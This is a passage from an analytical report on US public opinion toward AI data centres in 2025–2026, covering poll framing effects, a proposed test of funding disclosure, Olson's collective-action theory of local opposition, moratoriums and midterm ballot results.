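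Separate polls suggest that support for data centres might depend heavily on how they are described. In May 2026 Gallup found that more than 70% of Americans opposed a data centre near them. The same month, Napolitan News Service (2026) told 1,000 registered voters that data centres power the internet used for remote work, telehealth, streaming and smartphones, then found that they favoured one in their community by 49% to 40%. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), a poll for environmental campaigners, found that voters supported data centres run on clean energy by 25 points. The samples and questions differ, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the descriptions, but they are large enough to make any single figure on data centres suspect.

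None of these tests shows how people react when they learn who paid for a message. The Guardrails poll came closest, but voters only predicted how they would react to AI super PAC money. A direct test would show everyone the same argument for an AI safety law and randomly assign them to be told nothing about its funding, that Anthropic paid for it, or that a philanthropist did. A matching test would name Andreessen Horowitz as the sponsor of an argument against the law. With support at around 60%, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a 5-point change.

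### How data-centre opposition became organised

In December 2025, most Americans had still heard little or nothing about data centres (Aton, 2025, *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds*). Opposition then rose from 42% of voters that month to 63% in July, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026). In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by 12 points between the spring and summer, to 61%, while respondents' views of AI in general hardly changed. In the NBC exit poll in November, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community.

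Olson's theory explains why this concern produced organised action when more general worries about AI did not. Suppose a data centre would add $2 a month to the bills of a million electricity customers for ten years and take $20,000 off the value of each of 300 nearby homes. The customers would lose $240 million in total and the neighbours only $6 million. Now suppose that a $30,000 lawyer would cut the chance of approval by 20 percentage points. That is worth $4,000 to each neighbour and $48 to each customer:

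$30,000 ÷ $4,000 = 7.5 neighbours

$30,000 ÷ $48 = 625 customers

Eight neighbours can therefore pay for the lawyer and come out ahead. The customers together have 40 times as much to lose, but they would have to find 625 people willing to pay $48 each. The customers can also free-ride on the neighbours, whose efforts to protect their own homes also protect everyone's bills.

The decision is also local, so opponents need to persuade a council or a few thousand voters rather than 60 senators. More than 500 jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans before the midterms, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). In November, voters approved about 40 of 41 local measures, most of which restricted data centres. Support reached 77% in Edgewater, Florida, and 82% in Alhambra, California. These votes are firmer evidence than a poll because they had consequences,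 but places where opposition was already strong were more likely to hold them.

The concentrated stake of people living nearby cannot explain all of the opposition, however. About 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data centre, according to Pew figures cited by Fortune (2026). Even if all of them opposed another one, nearly half of the 70% who told Gallup they were opposed would live farther away. In the August survey covered by Talking Points Memo, 28% of respondents gave environmental reasons in their own words, 15% mentioned quality of life, 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and 10% mentioned utility costs. Neighbours do much of the organising, but they can win votes because many other people already dislike data centres for their own reasons.

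This opposition has hurt the industry more than most safety campaigns have. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reported in October that public opposition had stalled or blocked more than $100 billion in projects. The opposition also changed politicians' positions. Governor Greg Abbott, who had promoted Texas as the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, announced in 2026 that the state would stop issuing new data-centre permits, but he still lost to a Democrat who wanted a moratorium.

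Local victories do not necessarily lead to rules for frontier models. In Navigator's message test, the call for fairer terms scored far better than the call to slow or stop construction. A company could offer fairer terms by paying for its own power, without changing how it tests its models. Analysts cited by The Free Press Journal also expected some projects to move to other states.
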